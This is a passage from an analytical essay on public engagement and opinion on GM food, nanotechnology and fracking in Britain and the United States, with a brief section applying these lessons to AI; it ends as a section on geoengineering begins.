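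The organisers had looked for signs of a coordinated campaign and found few. In a sample of 200 written answers, only three people had copied the same list of questions. But people with strong feelings can fill in a form without coordination, and observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour.

The evaluators did find that participants enjoyed the large meetings and generally thought the organisers ran them fairly. In the MORI survey, 77% of respondents said similar debates would be very or fairly useful for other new developments in science. But the organisers had too little time and money, and the debate had little influence, since the government later set its policy without clearly drawing on the results. MPs on the Commons environment committee called it "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism*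 (2003). In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one GM maize, but its maker, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks.

Soft Machines reports that Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, and Rogers-Hayden shared the common complaint that the GM Nation? debate came too late, when commercial growing was already imminent. British institutions took this as a reason to consult the public earlier, or "upstream", on nanotechnology. The lateness probably did some damage, because many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds and were using the debate as camouflage. An earlier debate would have given them less reason to think so. But opposition to GM had been near its peak four years before the debate began, so the debate cannot have caused it.

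### American opinion after a similarly late start

The United States held no national debate before GM crops spread across its farmland, so it offers a test of whether the lack of early engagement was to blame. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held three public meetings on GM food in late 1999, when farmers had been growing the crops for several years. As late as January 2015, the National Academies held a workshop on how scientists should talk to the public about GM crops. Rhodes and Sawyer (2015) record in *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* that Dietram Scheufele opened the workshop by calling GM research "highly politicized".

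He was right if he meant that interest groups fight over it, but the two parties' supporters had not taken opposite sides. A July 2015 Pew Research Center report found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on whether GM food is safe. In 2016, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats told the centre that GM food is worse for people's health than other food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s something Americans disagree about* (2016). In each party, 16% cared a great deal about the issue.

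There are faint signs that strong party identification is linked to views on GM food. A researcher quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project found that people who called themselves strong Democrats were more likely to consider it safe. On food policy more broadly, Purdue University's *Americans on both sides come together over food policy* (2020) reports that Republicans and Democrats were closer on several questions in 2018 than in 2011.

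Americans hold similar views on GM food across party lines, but they are not enthusiastic about it. The Augusta Free Press reported that in 2014, 37% of adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The share of adults who thought it was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018 and 51% in 2019.

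More recent surveys show no recovery. Balagtas and Bryant (2025), in *Consumer Food Insights*, pooled monthly online surveys from March 2022 to November 2025 and found that 40% of people who received federal food assistance agreed that GM food is safe, compared with 35% of everyone else. Both figures are close to the 37% of 2014, though they come from an opt-in panel that was asked a different question. Phillips (2025), in *As Harvest Season Meets Holiday Tables*, reports that in March 2025 the International Food Information Council found that 20% of Americans had a favourable impression of biotechnology in food production and 37% had an unfavourable one.

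The latest figures by political party are for a related product, glyphosate, a weedkiller that farmers spray on many GM crops bred to survive it. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in April 2026 found that 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats favoured banning it. Supporters of the Make America Healthy Again movement, which is allied with the Republican administration, were barely more supportive of a ban than other people.

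Late engagement on GM food did not split Americans by party, and party leaders did not fight over it. Members of both parties voted for the national GM food labelling law that Congress passed in 2016. The American case therefore fits the theory that party leaders matter more than timing, although one case cannot prove it.

### Why Europe's dispute was fiercer

Late engagement alone also cannot explain why Europe stopped approving GM crops while America kept planting them. The most common explanation for Britain is the BSE crisis, in which officials assured the public that beef was safe and then had to admit that the disease could kill people. Participants in GM Nation? cited BSE as proof that governments may not know enough and can be too close to food producers. The United States had no such crisis in the 1990s. But BSE cannot account for all of Europe, since Austria banned a GM maize in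 1997 and did not find its first case of BSE until 2001.

A more general distrust of regulators may have mattered, and its most vivid cause in Britain was BSE. Only 7% of the people who returned feedback forms were confident that anyone was regulating GM crops carefully. The distrust extended beyond activists, since 79% of the representative MORI sample agreed that organisations separate from government should regulate GM food. In America, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture are still more trusted than distrusted as sources on food, according to Balagtas and Bryant's surveys. That is weak evidence about the 1990s, but it fits this explanation.

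The lack of labels angered Europeans, who felt that importers had taken away their choice. Americans had no labels either, but many did not notice that they were eating GM food. Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* reports that 48% of Americans surveyed in 2016 said they ate little or no GM food, although most processed food in the country contained GM ingredients. Missing labels seem to cause controversy only when someone draws attention to them.

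In Britain, campaign groups did that. Friends of the Earth led the opposition, and the National Federation of Women's Institutes urged its members to attend the GM Nation? meetings. Retailers then made the opposition effective by removing GM products, which gave farmers a reason not to grow them, whatever the government decided. But they were partly reacting to their customers, so their withdrawal was a result of the conflict as well as a cause.

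European law helped the opposition last. The chairman of the House of Commons science committee, quoted in Innogen's *New House of Commons Report on GM Crops* (2015), complained that countries opposed to GM crops could stop other countries from growing them. American opponents had no comparable veto. About half of Americans also came to think GM food was worse for their health, so the difference between Europe and America may owe less to public opinion than to what opponents could block.

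### How firmly opponents hold their views

A debate can harden without following party lines, and some opposition to GM food is very firm. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, found that 64% of their American sample opposed it. Of those opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were also more disgusted than others by the thought of people eating GM food. New safety data should have little effect on someone who truly holds such a view, but it is easy to agree with a sweeping statement in a survey, and some respondents may not hold the view that firmly.

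Pew's 2016 survey suggests that opinions were much less firm. When given "not sure" as an option on the health effects of GM food, 26% of respondents chose it. When interviewers pressed them for a leaning, 58% of this group said GM food was neither better nor worse than other food. The firmest critics were among the 16% of adults who cared a great deal about the issue. Three-quarters of those adults thought GM food was worse for health, compared with 17% of people who cared little or not at all.

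Opinions may have become somewhat firmer since. Phillips reports that the share of Americans who said they knew too little to judge food biotechnology fell from 25% in 2016 to 15% in 2025, while the share with an unfavourable view grew. Pew also found that half of those who had heard a lot about GM food thought it worse for health, compared with 20% of those who had heard nothing about it. This does not prove that information caused the worry, because worried people also read more about the subject.

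The two 2016 surveys used different samples and questions, but their results are compatible. If 45% of Americans would ban GM food on principle and only 16% care a great deal about it, most of the absolute opponents seldom think much about it. They might be hard to persuade, but few are likely to choose a candidate because of it.

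## Nanotechnology: early engagement and little conflict

Nanotechnology became the test case for upstream engagement, as British institutions tried to avoid repeating the late debate over GM crops.

### Fear of another GM dispute

In the early 2000s nanotechnology looked likely to become controversial. Governments were promoting it as a new industrial revolution, and by 2005 Europe, the United States and Japan were each spending more than $1.2 billion a year on research, up from about $100 million a decade earlier. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth and ETC Group disputed assurances that it was safe. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had publicised the idea of "grey goo", in which tiny self-replicating machines turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves. In 2003 the Prince of Wales also spoke out, and British newspapers began covering the subject.

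Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006), in *Governing at the Nanoscale*, describe how avoiding "the next GM" came to seem critical to public acceptance of nanotechnology. They thought the comparison was weak because a GM crop is a particular kind of product, while nanotechnology covers products and processes as different as sunscreens and computer chips. That difference may be a large part of why nanotechnology met little conflict, since it is hard to campaign against such a broad category.

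The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into the safety, ethics and social effects of nanotechnology. Their working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and a member of an environmental organisation. It heard from companies, regulators and campaigners. It also commissioned a national survey and two workshops with members of the public, which Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon call unusual for the two academies. Survey respondents who could say what nanotechnology was were fairly positive about it. Workshop participants, who could question a scientist, liked the benefits but worried about long-term risks and who would be in control. The group's July 2004 report made 21 recommendations, on subjects from workplace safety to public dialogue.

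In the United States, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required public discussions of nanotechnology and studies of its social implications. The federal government funded bodies such as the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. In *Not by experts alone*, a 2010 column for *Nature*, Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at the same university, welcomed these requirements but called the effort "minuscule" compared with the nanotechnology programme as a whole.

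### The Nanojury

The best-known British exercise was the Nanojury of 2005. Doug Parr of Greenpeace UK and Mark Welland, a materials scientist at Cambridge, had the idea, the *Guardian* joined as media partner, and a research centre at Newcastle University ran the sessions. Sponsoring the jury was a change for Greenpeace, which had protested against GM crops. Parr hoped the jury would show who has power over the direction of research.

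*The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* is an account by Singh, one of the jury's organisers. The team recruited 25 people in West Yorkshire, some at random from the electoral roll and others through community groups. For the first six weeks the jurors discussed a subject they had chosen, young people and exclusion, and questioned youth workers, drug rehabilitation workers and senior police officers. For the next six weeks they discussed nanotechnology, and the organisers chose both the subject and the witnesses, who came from universities, industry and campaign groups. Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, left the room while the jurors worked out their questions, then returned to answer them. At the end the jurors wrote recommendations on how nanotechnology should develop.

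No government decision visibly changed. In September 2005 the Department of Trade and Industry promised to respond to the recommendations "in the short term". When Singh wrote about the project, the department had neither replied nor explained its silence.

Singh's main criticism is that nanotechnology was remote from the jurors' lives. They were worried about crime, schools and drug use, in an area of recent economic decline. Yet most of the scientists and policy-makers listened only to the sessions on nanotechnology and missed the subject on which the jurors had some expertise and wanted urgent action. The jury's design supports the criticism, because the same people considered one topic they had chosen and one the organisers had chosen. The jurors helped to find the witnesses for their own topic, but Singh thinks they had "little more than a passive role" in the one on nanotechnology.

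### The Nanodialogues and a funding decision

In 2005 the government also funded the Nanodialogues, four exercises to test whether upstream engagement was useful. Each had a partner that might act on the results: the Environment Agency, two research councils working together, the consumer goods company Unilever, and the development charity Practical Action. The Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* covers its exercise. One of the four considered a plan to clean polluted groundwater with nanoparticles. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the partners used what they heard to help develop their policies, but this is too vague to be evidence that a particular decision changed.

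Other exercises were not tied to any decision. Kearnes and his co-authors ran five focus groups in London and Manchester, then brought 12 nanoscientists and 12 members of the public together for a day at the Natural History Museum. They found the conversation surprisingly open, with plenty of common ground. By 2007 British organisers were hearing much the same views everywhere. People were excited about medicine and renewable energy, but uneasy about toxic particles and who controls new technology.

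The healthcare dialogue of 2008 was different because the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had not yet decided how to spend the £15 million it planned for nanotechnology in medicine and wanted to narrow the programme's scope. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, describes the process in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. The contractor recruited 22 people in each of four cities (London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea), and each group met twice. Scientists and social scientists took part in the workshops, and council staff attended.

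The organisers asked participants to weigh up six possible uses that academics, doctors and companies had identified. Participants favoured early diagnosis of disease most, because they thought it would help them change how they lived. Drugs that target diseased tissue more precisely came second. Participants were less enthusiastic about new drug discovery, germ-killing surfaces and materials for regrowing tissue. They had the strongest misgivings about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a condition and treat it automatically.

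The council's expert advisers then recommended the public's top two choices, and the council invited proposals on them. In Corbyn (2008), *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, Jones recalled that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics. He knew of no earlier case, in Britain or elsewhere, where a public consultation had tangibly determined research funding. The headline was too strong. A week later, in *Hang on a nanosecond!*, Blackwell (2008) replied for the council that the dialogue had been one source of advice on one call for proposals, and that researchers could still apply for money in every area of nanotechnology.

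Even with that correction, 88 members of the public probably did influence how a public body spent £15 million. Nobody can know what the advisers would have chosen without them, but the scientists' enthusiasm for theranostics suggests that the public's doubts made a difference. Doubleday and Teubner (2012), in *Public Dialogue Review*, also credit the dialogue with shaping the call. They compared six dialogues run by British research councils and found that the relevant decision-makers had been involved in every one that had a positive effect, and that the choice of method mattered less. This would explain why the healthcare workshops had an effect and the Nanojury, whose jurors could only send their recommendations to a ministry, did not.

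### What balanced information did to opinion

Organisers had reason to hope that people would grow more favourable to nanotechnology, or at least stay calm, as they learned about it. In polls, the few Americans who knew about the technology mostly liked it. Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether learning about it had this effect in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* online in December 2008 and in print in 2009.

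*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 American adults, drawn from a large online panel and weighted to match the population. The survey took about ten minutes. Roughly 1,500 respondents read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs in random order, one listing benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one listing possible risks, including harm from breathing in particles and invisible devices for spying on people.

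Everyone then judged whether the benefits or the risks were greater, and whether by a little or a lot. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. They also placed each person on two scales of values. The first runs from "hierarchical" people, who are comfortable with differences of rank, to "egalitarian" people, who object to them. The second runs from "individualists," who think people should fend for themselves, to "communitarians," who put collective needs first. The theory of cultural cognition predicts that hierarchical individualists will play down technological risks and that egalitarian communitarians will take them seriously.

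| Group | Average score, definition only | Average score, with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Whole sample | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Among people who had read only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were, contrary to expectation, more favourable than hierarchical individualists, but only slightly. Among those who had read the balanced text, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points. The average for the whole sample hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

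The experiment also cast doubt on the polls as evidence that familiarity with nanotechnology makes people favour it. Of the people who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, guns and gay marriage, which their knowledge of nanotechnology could not explain. Individualists were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to dismiss risks in general. Giving information to people who were new to the subject did not make them more favourable overall.

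These results show that even-handed facts can divide people on a subject most of them have barely heard of, and they are often taken as a warning that informing the public will polarize it. But a gap of 0.24 is modest on a scale from 1 to 4, and both cultural groups stayed above the midpoint, still leaning slightly towards benefits. The groups include many people with mild values, so those with strong ones may have moved further apart. The informed sample was also small, with fewer than 100 people on average in each of the four combinations of values. Kahan and colleagues report a statistically significant divergence between liberals and conservatives as well as between the cultural groups, but none between Republicans and Democrats.

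The experiment also did not test public engagement, because participants read a text alone and could not question a scientist or hear from someone with a different view. In *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) themselves warned that the laboratory conditions were remote from real nanotechnology research. They thought polarization was likely if nobody acted to prevent it, but not inevitable.

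Two follow-up experiments support that caution. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. People with different values disagreed less when both sides of the argument included experts who shared each group's values. In the other, the researchers varied which uses of nanotechnology the text emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods led individualists to see more benefit and egalitarians more risk, while emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Describing a commercial product for cleaning up the environment did not reduce the division, though the team had hoped it would appeal to both groups. Describing nanotechnology as protection against another danger, such as arsenic in water, made people see nanotechnology as riskier.

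Someone planning a public meeting could take practical advice from this, mainly to invite speakers with differing outlooks, but it is harder to use it to forecast public attitudes. John Gastil, a member of the team, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power or climate change once nanotechnology had a higher profile in the media and the public imagination. Nanotechnology never became that prominent, so his prediction has not been tested.

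### Did engagement keep the peace?

The expected public outcry over nanotechnology never came. *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, a 2018 post on the science and society blog Making Science Public, leaves the cause open, saying that nanotechnology escaped "despite of (or because of)" all the engagement. Public awareness also stayed low, which could explain the calm even if citizens' juries and other engagement had no effect.

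Exercises this small can hardly have changed national opinion directly, so if engagement prevented a conflict, it must have done so indirectly, perhaps by drawing in campaigners who would otherwise have led the opposition or by getting regulators to deal with the risks before anyone was hurt. Greenpeace's part in the Nanojury fits the first explanation, but it is only one campaign group, and it may have been willing to sponsor a jury because its supporters were not angry about nanotechnology in the first place.

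The calm may also have had other causes. Campaigners against nanotechnology had no target as clear as Monsanto's unlabelled soya. People encountered nanotechnology in products such as better sunscreens and faster computers, and few thought of these as one technology. Singh's criticism supports this explanation, since if nanotechnology seemed remote to people who spent six weeks discussing it, the wider public was unlikely to protest against it.

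American party leaders did not take opposite sides on nanotechnology, so the case cannot show whether the timing of engagement matters more than party leaders' behaviour. Many engagement exercises took place and no conflict followed, which counts a little against the fear that engagement causes conflict. But few people noticed the exercises, so this evidence is also weak.

Some advocates of engagement, including Wilsdon, have since made more modest claims for it. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) call engagement "necessary but insufficient" for opening up science and its governance, and admit that people like themselves could be accused of over-promising.

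There were still public protests against nanotechnology, and environmental extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers in the field. The attacks were far worse for those scientists than hostile public opinion would have been. But a few people can turn violent while the public remains indifferent, and more citizens' juries seem unlikely to have stopped them.

### The argument from nanotechnology to AI

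In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation at Arizona State University, wrote in The Conversation that nanotechnology had been "the artificial intelligence of its time". They argued that the field had avoided a backlash by working with a wide range of people, many of whom knew little about the science, and that this had helped it thrive. They saw no comparable effort in AI. The White House was giving priority to meetings with the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They warned that AI was advancing so fast that time for broader engagement was running out.

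Maynard had co-chaired the American government's working group on the health and environmental implications of nanotechnology, and had been chief science adviser to the Washington project that helped fund Kahan's experiments. He therefore knew the history at first hand, but he was also judging his own work. The article treats nanotechnology's success as evidence that engagement worked, without comparing nanotechnology with a similar technology developed without engagement. Much of what it praises, such as technical standards and partnerships between agencies and companies, is not public engagement in the narrower sense, because ordinary citizens had little part in it.

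AI differs most from nanotechnology in how much public attention it received. According to the 2018 blog post, awareness of AI was already quite high, and opinion was forming around two poles, enthusiasm and fear. If nanotechnology caused little conflict mainly because few people thought about it, AI developers could not have achieved the same result by holding more meetings.

By contrast, the argument that public engagement leads to better decisions holds up well. Maynard and Dudley say that people who do not understand a technology's details can often understand its implications, and the healthcare workshops support this. Participants with no training in nanotechnology saw that an automatic device might take away their control over decisions about their treatment. The scientists had been excited about the technology despite this drawback. In Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with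 policy in nanomedicine* (2008), Jones expected the same worry about control to arise over other technologies, such as self-driving cars.

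## Fracking: drilling before public debate

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and natural gas trapped in rock. A company drills down to a layer of shale, usually turns the well sideways to follow it, and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The pressure cracks the rock, the sand props the cracks open, and oil or gas flows up the well. Unlike nanotechnology, which had years of public dialogue and little conflict, fracking became a large American industry before most Americans knew much about it, and opinion on it divided by party.

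### The order of events

Companies had fractured ordinary wells since the late 1940s. Around 2000, drillers in Texas worked out how to do it cheaply in shale, and they soon combined it with horizontal drilling.

| Year | Drilling in the United States | Studies, rules and public debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Shale supplies less than 1% of the country's natural gas | Little national attention |
| 2004–05 | Shale drilling grows in Texas | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds little threat to drinking water from fracking coal seams; Congress exempts most fracking from the federal drinking water law |
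| 2008 | Companies lease land across Pennsylvania | New York holds back large-scale shale fracking while it reviews the risks |
| 2010 | Shale supplies over 20% of natural gas | The documentary *Gasland* reaches national television; the EPA holds public meetings about a new study |
| 2012 | Drilling continues to expand | Vermont becomes the first state to ban fracking |
| 2014 | Drilling continues to expand | New York announces a ban; researchers hold deliberative workshops in California |
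| 2015–16 | Fracking supplies about half of oil and gas | The EPA publishes its new study, first as a draft |

Issues in Energy and Environmental Policy puts fracking's share of American oil and gas at less than 5% around 2005. Congress asked the EPA to study fracking in 2009, but by the time the agency finished, fracking was already well entrenched. The 2015 draft reported no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. After its scientific advisers questioned the support for that phrase, the agency dropped it from the final version and concluded that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances.

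At the EPA's consultation meetings in 2010, residents each had a few minutes to tell officials what the agency's study should cover, while drilling continued. New York is the main exception to the pattern of drilling before public debate. The state collected tens of thousands of public comments before deciding not to allow large-scale shale fracking.

### What Americans knew in 2012

Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Oil and Gas Production Grows* (2012) found that in March 2012, 37% of Americans had heard nothing at all about fracking and only 26% had heard a lot. A University of Texas at Austin poll found that 62% of respondents were unfamiliar with it despite intense media coverage.

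The most detailed early survey took place that September. *"Fracking" controversy and communication* (Boudet, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) analyses the answers of a representative sample of 1,061 adults, and the Yale Project on Climate Change Communication's *Fracking In the American Mind* (2012) gives the full results. Asked what first came to mind at the word "fracking", 58% of those who answered said they didn't know or gave a vague or irrelevant reply, and only 7% mentioned environmental effects. After reading a one-sentence definition, 22% supported fracking, 20% opposed it, and 58% were undecided or didn't know.

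But the minority who had a view already tended to split along political lines. Among conservatives, 37% supported fracking and 10% opposed it, while among liberals 12% supported it and 39% opposed it. About half of each group were undecided.

People who had heard more about fracking were more likely to take a side. Of those who had heard nothing, 80% were undecided. Of those who had heard a lot, 5% were undecided, 52% were opposed and 43% were in favour. A researcher quoted by Climate Central (2013) said that education leads to stronger opinions, and that the survey supported a more formal and objective effort to teach people about fracking's benefits and drawbacks. But a Pew survey in September 2013 found a wider partisan gap among people who knew more about energy. Among those who knew that American energy production was rising mainly because of oil, coal and gas, 69% of Republicans and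 30% of Democrats (counting independents who lean towards each party) favoured more fracking, a gap of 39 points. Among everyone else, the gap was 17 points. People who follow energy news also tend to follow politics, so the knowledge itself may not have caused the wider gap.

### The partisan gap from 2012 to 2026

Pew has asked about fracking for longer than most pollsters, though it has changed its methods. The party figures come from Pew's own reports, except those for November 2014, which appear in *Fracking Support Plummets* (2014).

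| Pew survey | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 (only people who had heard of fracking) | 73% | 33% | 40 points |
| March 2013 | 66% | 33% | 33 points |
| September 2013 | 58% | 33% | 25 points |
| November 2014 | 62% | 29% | 33 points |
| May 2024 (online, including leaners) | 68% | 23% | 45 points |

The first row exaggerates the early gap because it leaves out people who had never heard of fracking. If they are counted as not in favour, about 50% of all Republicans and 20% of all Democrats supported it in March 2012, a gap of roughly 30 points. Pew Research Center's *Keystone XL Pipeline Draws Broad Support* (2013) reported a similar gap of 33 points a year later, when interviewers asked everyone the question.

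The gap's dip to 25 points in Pew Research Center's *Continued Support for Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013) could be chance, since sampling error alone could move it by about 8 points either way. But opposition to more fracking did rise, from 38% to 49% of Americans in six months and by 12 points among Republicans. Moderate and liberal Republicans ended up almost evenly split. By November 2014, opponents outnumbered supporters 47% to 41%, according to Roll Call's *Fewer Support Fracking and Keystone XL Pipeline* (2014).

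Between March 2013 and May 2024, the partisan gap grew by 12 points. *How Americans feel about hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports the later figures, which come from an online panel instead of telephone interviews. Hardly anyone skipped the question online, whereas 14% gave no opinion by telephone in March 2013. Pushing undecided people to choose may have raised Republican support, but it cannot explain why Democratic support fell by 10 points. Three-quarters of Democrats now oppose more fracking.

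Republican support had fallen to 56% by 2020 but recovered to 68% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views on Energy at the Start of Trump's Second Term* (2025). That report gives no figure for Democrats. But Pew Research Center (2025) found 45% of all adults in favour and 51% opposed, which implies that Democratic support was still around a quarter or slightly less, and the gap between the parties about 45 points.

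The most recent Pew energy survey, in March 2026, asked whether the federal government should encourage oil and gas drilling, but did not ask about fracking. *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 62% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats agreed, compared with 51% and 19% in 2022, so the gap grew from 32 points to 44. The 2026 survey took place during the American conflict with Iran, when petrol prices were rising, but Republicans had already been moving towards fossil fuels for several years.

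American opinion on fracking meets two of the tests of a hardened debate. Most Republicans and most Democrats take opposite sides, and Republicans have always been more supportive. The evidence that people hold their views firmly is weaker. Republican opinion shifted substantially within six months in 2013, and in 2024 only 55% of Republicans under 30 favoured more fracking, compared with 78% of those aged 65 and over.

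### What could have divided the parties

The most likely cause of the early partisan gap on fracking is that Americans saw fracking as part of an existing dispute over energy. In September 2008, 87% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats wanted more offshore drilling, a gap of 32 points, about the same size as the early gap on fracking. The parties were also dividing over other kinds of energy. In 2006, 82% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favoured federal funding for research on wind, solar and hydrogen, but by March 2012 that 5-point gap had grown to 29. Someone who knew only that fracking was a way to get more oil and gas could guess which view their party held.

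At least at first, cues from political leaders explain less of public opinion on fracking than might be expected. In January 2012 President Obama praised natural gas in his State of the Union address and promised to develop it safely. Six weeks later, Democrats who had heard of fracking opposed it by 52% to 33%. Liberal Democrats opposed it most strongly, by 64% to 26%, while moderate and conservative Democrats were nearly evenly divided. Many Democrats seem to have followed their environmental values, or environmental groups, rather than their party's president.

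Opinion on the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried Canadian oil to the United States, looks more like a response to political leaders. In March 2013, 54% of Democrats favoured it. That June, Obama said he would approve it only if it did not significantly worsen carbon pollution, and by November 2014 Democratic support had fallen to 43%. The timing alone is weak evidence, because other things happened in those months, including a long campaign against the pipeline.

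National party leaders later took clearer sides on fracking, but the Democrats never settled on one position. Several candidates for the party's 2020 presidential nomination promised a ban, but Joe Biden, who won it, did not. Kamala Harris supported a ban in 2019 but had dropped the idea by the 2024 campaign. She and Donald Trump argued over fracking in that campaign partly because Pennsylvania, a closely contested state, produces so much gas. Republican attitudes followed the change of president more closely. *How Americans View National, Local and Personal Energy Choices* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) found a major turn towards fossil fuels among Republicans after the 2020 election.

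The opposition's best-known image comes from *Gasland*, in which a man sets light to the water from his tap. The film's director, Josh Fox, also interviewed residents who blamed drilling for illness and polluted water. Colorado's Department of Natural Resources disputed the film's facts, and the industry responded with its own film. The sociologist Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues later found that local screenings in the states above the Marcellus Shale were linked to more protest, which made local bans more likely. But two years after the film came out, most Americans still knew little about fracking and few associated it with the environment. The film probably did more to mobilise activists than to divide the public. Its effect on the partisan gap cannot be measured, because no comparable survey by party exists from before its release.

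The groups campaigning on fracking also took time to settle their positions. The Sierra Club, one of the country's largest environmental organisations, accepted more than $25 million from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy between 2007 and 2010 for its campaign against coal. It then stopped taking the money and turned against gas. An early agreement that gas was a useful replacement for coal might have kept fracking out of party politics, but environmentalists abandoned that view before most voters had heard the argument.

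State bans came too late to have created the partisan gap over fracking. Vermont, which had almost no gas to extract, passed the first in May 2012, two months after Pew found Republicans and Democrats far apart. Bans may have reinforced the division by making fracking something that Democratic states forbid and Republican states allow, although a Republican governor signed Maryland's ban in 2017.

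Living near drilling seems to make people in both parties more favourable to fracking. Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Fracking and the Rightward Shift of Working Class Voters* compares Pennsylvanians in counties with and without drilling, using polls from 2011 to 2024. In both parties, people in drilling counties were more likely to think that the economic benefits outweighed the environmental risks, although Republicans were more positive than Democrats overall. American landowners often own the minerals under their land, so a family may receive royalties while its neighbours get the lorries, the noise and the worry about their water wells. The poll results suggest that the money influences opinion, though workers who depend on drilling may also have moved to those counties.

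### Deliberation and defeat in Britain

In Britain, the public had time to discuss fracking before it became an industry. The company Cuadrilla fractured the country's first shale gas well near Blackpool in 2011 and stopped after causing two small earthquakes. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had also examined nanotechnology, concluded in June 2012 that companies could manage the risks if regulators enforced good practice. The government let fracking resume that December, but no company fractured another shale well until 2018.

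In 2013 researchers held six in-depth focus groups around the country with participants from a range of backgrounds, most of whom were sceptical. According to Atlas of Science's *Framing fracking*, the researchers compared these discussions with how policy-makers presented the subject. Policy-makers relied on the deficit model, while the participants' concerns went well beyond measurable risks.

The following year Merryn Thomas, Tristan Partridge, Barbara Harthorn and Nick Pidgeon held day-long workshops for a joint American and British study in Los Angeles, Santa Barbara, London and Cardiff, all places without extensive shale development. The organisers gave participants from varied backgrounds a balanced set of possible risks and benefits to discuss. In both countries people talked mostly about the risks or doubted that the benefits would appear. They expected some people to bear the burdens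 while others made the money, and they saw shale as a short-term answer and wanted renewable energy instead.

The similarity between the countries is striking because fracking was already a huge industry in one and barely existed in the other. But the groups were small and two Californian cities are hardly typical of the United States, so the workshops cannot show how Republicans in Texas would have reacted. They are more useful when compared with the nanotechnology workshops that Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues held in both countries in 2007, where participants dwelt on benefits more than risks. Similar formats produced nearly opposite moods, so deliberation alone does not seem to push people towards either acceptance or fear.

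British opposition to fracking grew in the years after these discussions. In December 2013, the energy department's regular survey found that 27% of people supported fracking and just over a fifth opposed it. By March 2019, 12% supported it and 40% opposed it. *Public perceptions of shale gas in the UK* warns of the pitfalls of using surveys to assess opinion on complex environmental issues, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large shift in answers to a repeated question.

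Protests and earthquakes reached far more people than the workshops and focus groups had. Ministers handled local consent badly. Companies offered communities £100,000 for each exploratory site they fractured and 1% of any later revenue, which opponents called a bribe. Lancashire's councillors rejected Cuadrilla's plans in 2015, and the government overruled them the next year. In August 2019 fracking at the site caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor, strong enough for many residents to feel, and that November the Conservative government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England. Liz Truss lifted it during her few weeks as prime minister in 2022, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it.

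Britain's deliberations took place early in the industry's development, but ministers had already backed shale gas from 2012 and had not tied any decision to what the participants thought. The deliberations failed to prevent opposition, or at least had no visible effect on it, but they did give an accurate early warning of it. Britain could act on its doubts with little economic disruption because it had almost no wells to close and no region that depended on them economically. An American government that wanted to do the same would have had to give up about half the country's oil and gas.

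## Geoengineering: early engagement and opposition all the same

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Researchers began consulting the British public about it before anyone had tested the equipment, which was earlier in the technology's development than the workshops on fracking. Opposition grew anyway. The two best-known field experiments never took place, and three American states have banned the technology.

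### Two ways to engineer the climate

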